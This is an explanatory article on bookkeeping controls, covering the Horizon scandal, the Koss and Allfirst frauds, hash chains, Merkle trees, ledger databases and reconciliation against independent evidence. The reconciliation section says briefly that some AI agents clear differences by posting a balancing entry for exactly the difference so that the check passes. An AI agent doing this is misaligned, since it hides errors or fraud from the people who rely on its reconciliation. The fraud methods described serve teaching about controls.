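Review of privileged access received less attention. Fujitsu monitored some of the most powerful POLSAP logins and reviewed the results at a monthly security meeting, but nobody from the Post Office attended the December meeting that the auditors examined.

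A careless review does less harm if every privileged right expires at the end of the quarter unless a manager renews it and writes down why. A manager who does nothing will then cause some inconvenience, but she won't leave a former employee able to edit the database.

### Changes to the software itself

An administrator can also alter records by changing the program that writes them. A developer who changes how the accounting package handles freight invoices could affect thousands of journal entries without opening any of them. Firms therefore divide this work too, so that one person writes a change, another tests and approves it, and a third releases it into the live system.

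Ernst & Young rated weaknesses in this process as high priority. Between April and November 2010, five people who could write changes to POLSAP had also released a total of 30 changes into the live system. In a separate sample of 18 POLSAP changes, the auditors found no evidence of testing for nine, and no evidence that anyone had authorised five of them before work began. They then sampled 30 changes to Horizon and found no record that the Post Office had tested any of them.

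Fujitsu may have tested all 30 changes itself, even where records are missing. But the Post Office was not usually involved in testing fixes or routine maintenance, so it had to take Fujitsu's word that they worked.

The auditors recommended that the Post Office run its own periodic review of access, and that the reviewer have limited access so that they would not be reviewing their own rights. In its replies, the Post Office left much of the work to Fujitsu, whose line managers would review their own staff's rights every quarter. The Post Office would receive a report and check a sample of changes. The auditors had also raised the option of a formal assurance report on Fujitsu's controls, but Fujitsu indicated that this would cost too much, and the Post Office preferred to improve the existing audit process.

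The main weakness remained after these promises. Throughout 2012, the log of privileged users still showed only when they logged on and off. Fraser found that Fujitsu had not properly controlled its powerful roles even after the 2011 audit, and that the problems with records and controls seemed to have continued until about 2017. He singled out the APPSUP role, which the auditors had specifically flagged.

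### What Fujitsu could do to a branch's records

Before the 2019 trial, there was a bitter dispute over whether anyone outside a branch could alter its records. Fraser concluded that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data, rebuild that data, and install software fixes that affected it, all without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent.

The Post Office's own power was much narrower. Its staff could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, but only while physically in the branch, and they could not edit or delete transactions. The Post Office had told the court that it could not insert transactions in this way.

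At Fujitsu, the whole software support team had the APPSUP role for many years, although internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to have it. The experts for both sides agreed that anyone with the role could do more or less as they liked. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that a transaction injected remotely would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. The audit log could therefore identify the wrong person.

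Nobody can say how often Fujitsu changed branch data. The subpostmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of the APPSUP role between 2009 and 2019, which the Post Office's expert equated to about one each working day. The count covers only one of several powerful roles and omits the system's first nine years. It also includes any uses in which an engineer changed nothing. Fraser estimated from the available records that Fujitsu changed branch data roughly once a day, and blamed the company's poor record-keeping for the lack of a better estimate.

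The judge did find that using these powers had made branch records less reliable in some cases. But much of the judgment concerns software bugs, which could produce a shortfall without anyone changing the data. He did not decide any individual subpostmaster's claim, so the judgment does not show how many shortfalls came from remote changes. Even an honest engineer could cause a shortfall by making a mistake while repairing a fault.

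### When the company that can change a record also vouches for it

A subpostmaster who faced an unexplained shortfall had few ways to investigate it. She could see her branch's transaction log for 42 days, later extended to 60, and print it on a long till roll. She could not record a dispute in Horizon, because its designers had deliberately left out that function. To open for the next trading period, she had to complete the current period's statement using Horizon's figures. She had to make good a shortfall under £150 straight away, but could ask for time to pay a larger one.

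She could call the helpline, but the Post Office could not diagnose the problem alone either, and relied on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug had caused a shortfall. The only record of which keys someone had pressed in the branch was in audit data that the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu under a scale of charges. So Fujitsu ran the software, could alter the records without the branch knowing, and also told the Post Office whether those records were right.

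Fujitsu's staff knew more than the company disclosed. In February 2006, one of them wrote that a fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that on too many occasions, staff ruled out user error and then closed the report with a misleading code. They also sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters about a problem. Fujitsu tried to keep its powers over branch data from the court until shortly before the trial. It may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office, which had made misleading public statements as a result.

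The Post Office's expert witness was formally independent of Fujitsu and should have provided a check on its claims, but he relied on Fujitsu's evidence and assumed it was true. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said that the company's staff could alter branch records without the subpostmaster knowing. The expert wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's own witnesses then corrected their statements and accepted what Roll had said.

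He also calculated that a bug was overwhelmingly unlikely to have affected any of the subpostmasters in the case, given that Horizon had produced more than 3 million sets of branch accounts. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning. Fraser rejected this reasoning because a subpostmaster's debt depends on what happened in one branch in one period, which cannot be determined from millions of correct results elsewhere. One bug had probably been in the system from 2010 until its discovery in 2015, and it had affected branch records during that time.

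The Post Office compared some branch records with outside figures, such as those from banks and the lottery operator. When the two differed and staff decided the branch was wrong, they issued a "transaction correction", which the subpostmaster could accept or dispute by phone. Staff have issued more than 100,000 corrections a year since 2006. The Post Office has no full record of how many disputes subpostmasters won.

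According to the judgment, 23% of disputed corrections involving one bank, Santander, turned out to be wrong. There is no reason to assume that the same rate applied to all corrections, or to other banks and suppliers. Subpostmasters presumably challenged the corrections that looked most doubtful, though some may have accepted wrong ones because they had no evidence to dispute them.

The Post Office had chances to investigate. In July 2016, after a blog post about a subpostmaster's conviction, its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report answering the post's criticisms of Horizon point by point. A senior manager ordered an urgent review and cancelled it the same day. The published emails are too heavily redacted to show why, and no Post Office witness explained it. That same month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as not fit for purpose, while its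 solicitors told the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

### The inquiry

Many subpostmasters suffered more than debt. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the first volume of a public inquiry's final report, summarised in Payne's (2025) *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison.

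Sir Wyn was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet he wrote that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as that version was in use. He also found that Fujitsu employees had known about the bugs.

That volume deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and Sir Wyn has left blame for a later volume. Police are concentrating on 15 suspects and will set out their timetable once he publishes that later volume, Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected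 by Post Office scandals*.

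## Correcting entries without erasing them

Even honest bookkeepers make mistakes, so someone has to be able to correct the books. Fujitsu's engineers could do this by editing or deleting a branch's data, and for years their logs recorded too little to show what they had changed. Accountants prefer to leave the mistaken entry in place and add a correcting one. Software can enforce this practice, and fairly simple mathematics can reveal whether anyone has bypassed the software.

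### One mistake, two ways to correct it

In March, a haulier's invoice for £2,600 is in the furniture importer's uncoded purchases. The bookkeeper means to move it to freight costs but picks "warehouse repairs" from the list. The owner receives her March report on 5 April, and the bookkeeper notices the mistake on 9 April. Correcting it properly takes two new journal entries.

| Entry | Date | Debit | Credit | Reason and link |
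|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 14 March | Warehouse repairs £2,600 | Uncoded purchases £2,600 | Classify haulier's invoice |
| 1187 | 9 April | Uncoded purchases £2,600 | Warehouse repairs £2,600 | Wrong ledger account; reverses 1041 |
| 1188 | 9 April | Freight costs £2,600 | Uncoded purchases £2,600 | Wrong ledger account; replaces 1041 |

Entry 1187 is the reversing entry, and entry 1188 then does what 1041 should have done.

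The wrong correction is quicker. If the software allows it, the bookkeeper opens entry 1041 and changes the debit, leaving a single line.

| Entry | Date | Debit | Credit | Reason and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 14 March | Freight costs £2,600 | Uncoded purchases £2,600 | Classify haulier's invoice |

By the end of April, both methods give the same total in every ledger account. But after the edit, the owner's report for March shows £2,600 more in repairs than the books do. Nothing in the books explains the difference, so she can't tell whether the bookkeeper corrected a mistake or hid something.

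Even with the right method, repairs stay £2,600 too high in March and are £2,600 too low in April, although the total for the year is correct. Most firms can accept that. If a firm finds a large mistake in accounts it has already published, it may have to restate them, which means publishing corrected figures and stating that they have been corrected.

The link to entry 1041 matters because the importer may have several journal entries for £2,600. Ideally the bookkeeper only selects the entry, and the software creates the reversal and blocks any attempt to reverse the same entry twice. It should also record when she made the correction, separately from the accounting date, which she can choose.

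A reason code is a choice from a short list, such as "wrong amount", "duplicate" or "wrong ledger account". Codes are easier to count than free text. If "wrong amount" usually appears four times a month and then appears 30 times, all under one user account, the owner can start by reviewing that account's corrections. The code is only the bookkeeper's explanation, so the owner also needs to see the invoice behind the correction.

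The reviewer should read reversals of sales especially closely. A thief who has taken a customer's payment can reverse the genuine sale, and the books will no longer show any money missing.

### Closing a month

Once the owner has her report for March, the importer can close the month. The software then rejects any journal entry dated in March, so corrections have to go into April. This also stops the bookkeeper from back-dating a new entry to a month that nobody will look at again.

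Occasionally the firm has to reopen a month, for example because a large invoice arrived late and the bank wants accurate quarterly figures. Permission to reopen should belong to someone who cannot post journal entries. If the bookkeeper can move the closing date herself, the lock doesn't prevent her from changing a closed month. At the importer, the owner could hold this permission. She would reopen March for an afternoon, let the bookkeeper post the late invoice, close the month again and compare the new report with the old one. The audit log should record who reopened the month, when and why.

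A lock protects only closed months. The bookkeeper can still post a false entry dated today, and it will become part of the permanent record when April closes.

### Koss: a rule without a lock

Koss Corporation, a headphone maker in Milwaukee, required its chief executive, Michael Koss, to approve any change to a month's books after they closed, but its software could not enforce the rule. Sujata Sachdeva, the vice-president of finance, stole more than $30 million between 2004 and December 2009. The US securities regulator, the SEC, described how she did it in its *Complaint* (2010) against her and Julie Mulvaney, the senior accountant, whom it accused of helping to hide the thefts.

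Sachdeva spent most of the money on shopping. She used more than 500 cashier's cheques, which a bank draws on its own funds, and about 200 wire transfers, mainly to pay her credit card bills. Michael Koss was supposed to approve every invoice of $5,000 or more, but these payments did not go through the invoice system.

The stolen cash then had to be accounted for in the books. One set of false entries, dated July 2008, reduced a cash ledger account by $750,000. To balance this, the entries added $500,000 of headphones to inventory, cut liabilities by $50,000 and cut sales by $200,000.

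Mulvaney's files also described a "DC Wipe", short for debit/credit wipe, which cancelled a real sale in the books much as a reversing entry cancels a mistaken one. In February 2008, an overseas customer paid Koss $98,645.28. Mulvaney removed the sale by reducing five sales ledger accounts by different amounts that totaled the payment, which the SEC described as an attempt to avoid detection.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2011) against the company and Michael Koss, the software was almost 30 years old and Koss had twice put off proposals to replace it. Nobody could lock it at the end of the month, so Sachdeva and Mulvaney went back into closed months and made improper entries without Koss's authorisation. The software also kept no record of who had made an entry. The accounting department left its terminals unlocked and unattended and did not regularly change its passwords, so even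 a record of logins might have shown the wrong person.

The best evidence of who made the entries was Mulvaney's own binder, "the red book". She had handwritten false entries in it, initialled them under the heading "ENTERED" and filed computer print-outs showing them in the books.

The thefts grew from $5.1 million in the 2008 financial year to $8.5 million in 2009, and then to $10.3 million in less than six months. Koss reported $2,847,643 in cash at the end of September 2009. Koss Corporation's *Form 10-Q/A* (2010) corrected this to $3,103. American Express uncovered the fraud in December 2009, when it told Koss that company money was paying Sachdeva's personal card bills.

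Sachdeva pleaded guilty and received an 11-year prison sentence. The company and Michael Koss settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Koss Corporation and Michael J. Koss* (2011), and he agreed to return bonuses.

### Which control would have exposed the entries?

The SEC blamed the missing lock and audit log for "undetected post-closing changes", but did not quantify them. A lock would have forced Sachdeva and Mulvaney either to ask Michael Koss to reopen a closed month or to post the false entries in the current one. They would presumably have chosen the current month, because he did not review those entries either. An audit log would have shown the two accountants posting journal entries, but this was part of their job and might not have raised suspicion.

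Reviewing the entries would probably have worked better. Company policy required supporting documents for journal entries, and the false ones had none. Someone outside the accounting department could have taken a list of each month's manual entries straight from the system and asked for the documents behind the largest. An entry that cut sales and cash by $200,000 in September 2008 would have been hard to explain, because the customer had bought the headphones and paid for them.

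The reviewer would have needed to sort the list by each entry's total. The five reductions that hid the $98,645.28 sale averaged less than $20,000 each, so a search for single lines above $50,000 would have missed them.

An independent bank reconciliation should also have exposed the fraud, but only if it used a statement sent directly by the bank. Mulvaney had prepared at least one false bank statement, for July 2006, which left out two deposits and four withdrawals.

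After the fraud, Koss Corporation began requiring approval of all manual journal entries and requiring another person to review reconciliations. It also banned cashier's cheques, made the chief executive approve every wire transfer electronically and planned to buy a new computer system. Koss had earlier relied on its outside auditor, Grant Thornton, which did not detect the fraud. Koss later sued the firm.

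### Hash chains

A newer system would have given Koss an audit log, but an administrator might have been able to edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string called a fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

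In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry *i*. A toy function that is easy to check by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount of the new entry in pounds and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is taken as zero.

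| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 3 becomes £1,840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | £1,250 | 730 | 730 |
| 3 | £18,400 | 510 | 950 |
| 4 | £975 | 545 | 625 |
| 5 | £2,130 | 945 | 505 |

For entry 3, for example, 7 × 730 + 18,400 = 23,510, which gives 510.

Suppose an administrator changes entry 3 to £1,840. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets a fingerprint of 950 for that entry, but the log still has 510. If he replaces the 510 with 950, entry 4 no longer matches, because its stored fingerprint of 545 was computed from 510. To hide the change, he has to replace the fingerprints of entries 3, 4 and 5.

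A real hash function is much stronger. With the toy one, he could change £18,400 to £8,400 without affecting any fingerprint, because the last three digits are the same. A real one also covers the whole entry, including the date, the ledger accounts and the user account that posted it.

But a strong function does not stop the administrator from recomputing the chain, because H is public and a computer can replace thousands of fingerprints almost instantly. The chain is then consistent again, and the log alone contains no evidence of the change.

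The importer can prevent this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to its outside accountant. If she has 945 on file for entry 5 and the chain now gives 505, she knows that someone has changed at least one of the first five entries. She can keep the fingerprint without a copy of the books, but she has to store it somewhere the administrator can't reach.

The accountant also needs new fingerprints often. If the firm sends one only at the end of each month, the administrator can go back on the 20th and rewrite an entry from the 3rd, and the next fingerprint will already include the change.

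The log's operator might keep two versions of the log and show one to the accountant and the other to the tax office. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach deal with this by having the people who hold fingerprints of the log compare them, or by having the operator publish them so that everyone receives the same ones.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check because the firm has to work through every later entry to prove that one old entry still leads to the fingerprint on file. Crosby and Wallach estimated that this could take 800 MB of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million, compared with the 3 KB their own design needed.

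It is based on a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. *Verifiable data structures*, from Certificate Transparency, a project that keeps public logs of websites' security certificates, uses an example of four records with fingerprints A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing D and F together gives G. Hashing C and G together gives H, the top fingerprint, which depends on all four records.

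Suppose the accountant has H on file and wants to check record 1. The firm sends her that record and two fingerprints, B and G, without showing her the other three records. She computes A from the record, then C from A and B, then a top fingerprint from C and G. If that fingerprint matches H, the record is unchanged.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof. A proof needs three fingerprints for eight records and ten for 1,024. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes about 20 fingerprints.

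The accountant may also want to check that a longer log still contains everything from a shorter one. Suppose she has one top fingerprint from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the firm sends her five fingerprints: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one for entry 3, one for entry 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. She can recompute the old top fingerprint from the two that cover entries 1 to 3, and the new one from all five. If both match the ones she has, the first three entries have not changed.

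A small firm could easily run such a log. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it could log a million journal entries in less than ten minutes.

### False and missing entries

These methods reveal changes made after an entry joins the log, but not whether the entry was true to begin with. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user "could insert garbage", which the log would then preserve. A Merkle tree at Koss could have proved years later that Mulvaney's record of $500,000 in inventory was unaltered, without showing that the inventory was imaginary.

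A log also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The SEC alleged that Sachdeva and Mulvaney left more than $1.8 million of online and shop sales out of the books. The fingerprints would all have matched, and only records kept outside the books, such as the shop's till receipts, could have revealed the missing sales.

### Databases that keep history

Firms can buy databases with these features built in. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* describes two kinds of "ledger table" in SQL Server 2022 and its cloud versions. An append-only table accepts new rows but does not let users change or delete existing ones. An updatable table allows changes and keeps the previous version of each row in a separate history table. When Gupta (2021) changed a customer's balance from $80 to $150 in an updatable table, the table's history listed the deletion of the $80 row and the insertion of the $150 row.

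Both kinds use a Merkle tree to fingerprint the rows that each transaction changes. The database then combines transactions into blocks and chains the blocks together. It can automatically send the latest fingerprint to outside storage that does not allow changes. Microsoft acknowledges that an administrator who controls the machine can still edit the underlying files. Recomputing the fingerprints and comparing them with the copies in outside storage will reveal the change, unless the administrator can alter those copies too.

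Someone has to run that check to detect tampering. Vanhove (2026), in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, writes for Microsoft that many customers set up ledger tables and never verify them.

Oracle also sells two kinds of table. Its immutable tables accept new rows but don't allow changes to old ones, and its blockchain tables also chain the rows together. Neither kind has to keep rows forever. Anyone with permission to delete from a blockchain table can remove rows once their retention period has passed, according to Oracle's *DBMS_BLOCKCHAIN_TABLE*. A firm should therefore make that period at least as long as it may need the records.

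A cheaper option is an ordinary table where the firm gives the accounting package rights to add and read journal entries, but not to change or delete them. This stops a bookkeeper from editing entry 1041, but not an administrator who can change his own rights.

| Type of table | Can an ordinary user alter an old entry? | How the firm could detect an administrator's change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with restricted rights | No | An outside copy, or a log he cannot edit |
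| Insert-only, without a chain | No | An outside copy, or a log he cannot edit |
| Insert-only, with a chain | No | Recomputing the chain and comparing it with a fingerprint held elsewhere |
| Updatable, with history and a chain | Yes, but the old version remains | Recomputing the chain and comparing it with a fingerprint held elsewhere |

A vendor may also discontinue a specialised database while a firm still needs its records. AWS's page *Amazon Quantum Ledger Database* advertised a history that outsiders could verify, below a notice that the product was closed to new customers. Amazon had launched it in 2019 and ended support on 31 July 2025, a date that Willison (2024), in *30th July 2024*, found in its release notes. Amazon suggested moving to its Aurora PostgreSQL database, which keeps detailed audit logs but cannot verify them cryptographically, as Vanhove (2024) pointed out in *Moving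 from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*. Vanhove works for a competitor, but the lack of cryptographic verification matters to a firm that bought the product so that outsiders could check its records.

The importer probably doesn't need any of these products. It could use an ordinary accounting package that locks closed months and sends the outside accountant a full list of journal entries every week. She would have to compare each list with the last to see whether an entry had changed, and which one. A fingerprint would show only that something had changed, but it is shorter and doesn't show her the firm's business. The bookkeeper must not be able to edit the list before the accountant receives it.

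## Reconciling against evidence the account cannot change

Locks and fingerprints can prove that a journal entry has not changed since the bookkeeper posted it, but not that the delivery it records took place. Checking that requires comparing the books with a record the bookkeeper did not make. The reliability of the comparison depends on who controls that record.

### How to reconcile

Suppose the furniture importer's owner takes over reconciliation and leaves the bookkeeper her other four permissions. At the end of each month, the owner goes through six steps:

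1. Choose an outside record of the same facts. For cash, this is the bank's statement.
2. Get it directly from whoever produced it, without going through the bookkeeper.
3. Match the two records line by line.
4. Explain every item that appears in only one of them, with a document to support each explanation.
5. Note how long each unexplained item has been open, and escalate it when it reaches a set age.
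6. Have someone who neither posted the entries nor did the matching review the result and sign it.

Comparing only the totals is quicker, but two mistakes can cancel out. If the books omit a £500 receipt and a £500 payment, the totals still agree.

The age of a difference matters because most new differences are harmless. A payment recorded in the books on 30 April that leaves the bank on 1 May will appear on the next statement. If it is still unmatched in June, the bank probably never made it. A firm might have the owner review differences older than 30 days, and her outside accountant review those older than 60.

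The worst way to clear a difference is to post a journal entry for exactly that amount to a ledger account such as "sundry costs". The records then agree, so the reviewer sees no difference to investigate. People and some AI agents do this to finish on time.

In an office this small, the outside accountant can do the sixth step. She should look at the statement and the list of open items as well as the final page, which will nearly always show a difference of zero.

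### The £18,400, twice

On 22 April, the bookkeeper uses the bank's website to pay £18,400 to the invented haulier. She can then leave the payment out of the books, or enter an invoice and record the payment as freight. The month also has one ordinary difference between the books and the bank statement, a £2,250 payment that she made on 30 April and the bank processed on 1 May.

| | Payment left out | Payment booked as freight |
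|---|---|---|
| Cash ledger account, 30 April | £61,300 | £42,900 |
| Bank statement, 30 April | £45,150 | £45,150 |
| Less the payment that cleared on 1 May | £2,250 | £2,250 |
| Adjusted bank balance | £42,900 | £42,900 |
| Unexplained difference | £18,400 | £0 |

If she leaves it out, the owner finds a line on the statement with nothing to match it and can ask what it was without knowing anything about haulage.

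If the bookkeeper books it as freight, the reconciliation passes, because the bank and the ledger agree. The owner needs evidence about the lorry, and she could look in three places:

- The warehouse keeps a log of deliveries. Freight costs for April come to £78,400, but the log supports only £60,000 of them.
- The official register of companies may have no such haulier. If it does, the owner can call a number she has found herself and ask about the job.
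- The warehouse manager books the lorries, and he has no booking for this one.

The direction of the search also matters. The owner can find payments missing from the books by looking in the ledger for each item in the outside record, and invented costs by looking in the outside record for each item in the ledger.

### Testing whether evidence is independent

Evidence is independent if the user account being checked could not create, select, alter or delay it, or change the rule for matching it. The owner can apply this test to any record she plans to rely on.

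| Could the bookkeeper… | How she might do it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Create it? | Type the delivery note that supports the invoice | Use the log that the warehouse manager keeps |
| Select it? | Hand over statements for two of the firm's three bank accounts | Ask the bank for a list of every account |
| Alter it? | Download the statement, edit it and forward it | Download it herself |
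| Delay it? | Promise a haulier's statement next week, every week | Set a deadline, then contact the haulier |
| Change the matching rule? | Raise the difference that the software ignores from £50 to £20,000 | Keep that permission herself |

Someone who can either falsify the evidence or withhold it can defeat the check. At Koss, Mulvaney created a bank statement that left out deposits and withdrawals. In Dixon, the statements for the secret bank account were genuine, and Crundwell only had to keep them from her colleagues.

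Records that fail the test still have some use. If an honest bookkeeper compares the ledger with a statement she downloaded, she will catch her own typing errors. But the owner can't treat the result as evidence that the bookkeeper is honest.

Automatic bank feeds copy transactions from the bank into the accounting package without anyone handling the statement. They are suitable evidence for this reconciliation only if users cannot edit or delete the imported lines.

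### The three-way match

Before paying an invoice, many firms compare it with the order and a record of what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. Unlike a bank reconciliation, it can stop a payment before the money leaves.

For example, the warehouse manager orders four lorry loads at £650 each, and his log shows that three arrived. The haulier's invoice is for four loads, or £2,600. The invoice matches the order but not the log, so the importer pays £1,950 and queries the other £650.

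The invented haulier's invoice would fail because no order or delivery matches it. Matching would also catch the second copy of the Marsh invoice, even under a different supplier name, provided the software marks each delivery as used once it has been matched to an invoice. The only delivery that fits would already be matched to the first copy.

The match is weaker if one person can produce more than one of the documents. A clerk who both raises orders and records deliveries can make all three agree. Firms also tend to allow small differences so that rounding errors of a few pence don't delay payments. On £60,000 of freight a month, a 2% tolerance would let through up to £1,200 of overcharging.

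### Direct confirmation

The owner can also ask the other party to a transaction what its own records show. For this to count as independent evidence, she has to find the contact details herself, and the reply must come straight to her. Asking "What do we owe you?" is better than asking "Do you agree that we owe you £2,600?", because a busy clerk may agree to any reasonable figure. If no reply comes, the figure remains unconfirmed.

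If the owner asked Marsh Haulage for a statement, it would list one invoice for £18,400 and two payments of that amount. The bank reconciliation could not have revealed this.

Confirmation is unreliable when it comes from a party the thief controls. The invented haulier would confirm its own invoice, so the owner has to check that a supplier is genuine before relying on its answers.

### Allfirst: options that did not exist

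Some false entries move no cash, so a bank reconciliation has nothing to compare them with. John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, the Baltimore subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB), used such entries to hide losses that reached $691.2 million. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), known as the Ludwig report, describes how he did it. The investigators called their findings preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to talk to them.

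Around 1997, Rusnak lost heavily by betting that the yen would rise. He hid the losses with fake currency options. The buyer of an option pays a premium for the right to buy or sell a currency at a fixed price. The premium is large if the buyer could already profit by using that right.

Rusnak typically entered two options at once, both supposedly with the same bank in Tokyo or Singapore. In one, Allfirst sold an option that expired the same day. In the other, it bought an option that ran for about another month. If each premium was $10 million, the books would change like this:

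| Time | Option sold | Option bought | Net effect on the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusnak enters the pair | $10 million received, and a liability of $10 million | $10 million paid, and an asset of $10 million | None |
| End of that day | Expires, and the liability disappears | Still has weeks to run | A false asset of $10 million |
| About a month later | A new pair begins | Expires, and the new pair replaces it | The false asset remains |

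The pairs made no commercial sense. An option with a month to run should cost more than one that expires today, and a real bank would not let a valuable option lapse. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired within a day, and nobody looked at those options.

Allfirst had a control that should have caught this. Its policy required the back office, which processed and recorded trades, to confirm every trade with the other bank. Rusnak forged confirmations at first, but mostly stopped in September 1998. He had apparently persuaded the employee responsible that the pairs needed no confirmation because no cash changed hands overall. Confirming them would also have meant phoning Asia in the middle of the night.

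The employee later said that a meeting in early 2000 had approved this exception. The investigators could not find anyone else who remembered it, and the practice had begun well before then.

Internal auditors came close to finding the false currency options in August 2000, when they sampled 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them. Only one of the 25 was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options then on the books were false. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton calculated that checking one more currency option would have raised the chance of finding a false one to about 75%.

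### Exchange rates from the trader's computer

The people who checked Rusnak needed current exchange rates to value his trades. Allfirst used to print the rates from Reuters, a financial data service, and have its risk-control staff check them. In 2000, a risk-control analyst proposed a spreadsheet that would collect the rates automatically. Rusnak said he needed them too, and suggested supplying them from one of his own files. The analyst then built a system that copied rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and from there to a database that everyone used.

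Another analyst, from the bank's risk-assessment department, noticed the problem that July. "This is a failed procedure", she wrote in her notes. When she asked why the back office could not get its own rates, her colleague said Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a data feed.

In the spring of 2001, she and her successor asked Rusnak to email them the spreadsheet. Its cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, drew their figures from his computer instead of Reuters. Even then, Allfirst took about six months to fix the system, and the new download still ran at Rusnak's terminal, onto a disk that only the back office could use.

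The internal auditors were reassured that his prices matched an independent source when the bank fixed the system, but nobody checked whether he had used false rates earlier. AIB's experts later found that he had manipulated prices and seems to have stopped in April 2001, around the time his colleagues asked for the spreadsheet. The auditors' comparison was therefore accurate but did not cover the period of the manipulation.

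Rusnak also corrupted the bank's main measure of his risk, an estimate of how much he might lose. An employee was supposed to check the estimate independently, but used a spreadsheet that took data from Rusnak's computer. Rusnak entered imaginary late-afternoon trades that made his position look smaller. AIB found such trades on 52 of the 58 days it sampled. Anyone who had looked for them in the next day's trading records would have found them missing.

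### The phone calls

In early December 2001, a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets on the employee's desk with no confirmations attached. He said he told the employee to confirm them and all similar trades, though the employee remembered a weaker instruction. On 30 January 2002, the supervisor found two more. A search turned up 12 unconfirmed trades, and he had the employee phone the Asian banks that night. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

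Rusnak tried to replace this evidence with his own. By Friday morning he had left 12 written confirmations bearing counterfeit bank logos on the employee's desk. He had made them on his computer and kept them in a file called "fake docs". His colleagues thought they looked false and insisted on confirming by phone. The Asian markets were closed until Sunday night, so Rusnak promised to provide his broker's number by then. He never did, and on Monday he did not come to work.

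The fraud might have come to light soon anyway. The bank's treasurer had become alarmed by Rusnak's $25 billion of trading in December and had already ordered him to close his positions. But the losses had grown from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001, so a few phone calls in 1999 could have prevented most of them.

The calls revealed only part of the loss. False assets accounted for $291.6 million of the final total, and debts missing from the books for another $397.3 million. Rusnak had raised cash by selling real options to other banks, then entered false trades to make it appear that Allfirst had bought them back. AIB established the full loss by reviewing the transactions of all 71 banks and firms he had supposedly traded with.

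Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton recommended confirming every trade immediately, even if no cash moves, and having an independent group review how long trades have gone unconfirmed. Once a year, the bank should confirm all open trades with every counterparty as of the same date. Risk-control staff should check prices directly with a market source. The investigators also wanted daily statements from the brokers who handled many of Rusnak's real trades. He had been entering false deals in Allfirst's records of those trades and reversing them before each monthly settlement, so comparing records only on settlement day would have missed them.

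### Macy's: real payments, missing costs

An employee responsible for the cost of delivering small packages at Macy's, the American department store chain, used journal entries to hide costs. Lake (2024) reported that the concealment began with one mistake, which the employee then covered up for years.

The entries were accruals, which record a cost that the firm has incurred but not yet paid. If a store expects $10 million of bills from delivery companies and accrues only $9 million, its recorded costs and debts are both $1 million too low, but it can still pay the bills in full when they arrive. According to Fortune (2024), Macy's found no sign that the false entries had affected its payments to suppliers or its management of cash, so a bank reconciliation would probably have passed every month.

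The employee hid about $151 million in costs between late 2021 and late 2024, or about 3.5% of the $4.36 billion that Macy's recorded in delivery costs over the period. That small share may be why nobody noticed the gap in the totals. The company concluded that the employee had acted alone and not for personal gain. Its finance chief said, "This was not theft", as quoted in Fox Business' *Macy's gives update on employee who hid $151M*.

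Macy's had controls over these accruals, but the employee falsified the documents supporting the accruals. According to a passage from the company's filing on TipRanks, the controls failed because their design did not allow for an employee trying to get round them. In its later annual report, Macy's said it had redesigned the controls and now checked that the information used in them was reliable. The obvious independent evidence would be a list of unpaid bills, supplied directly by each delivery company.

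### Citigroup: two approvals and a balance check

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, traced the error to four small payments that got stuck after a sanctions check. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

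A second employee checked the transaction and also missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the entry went through. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

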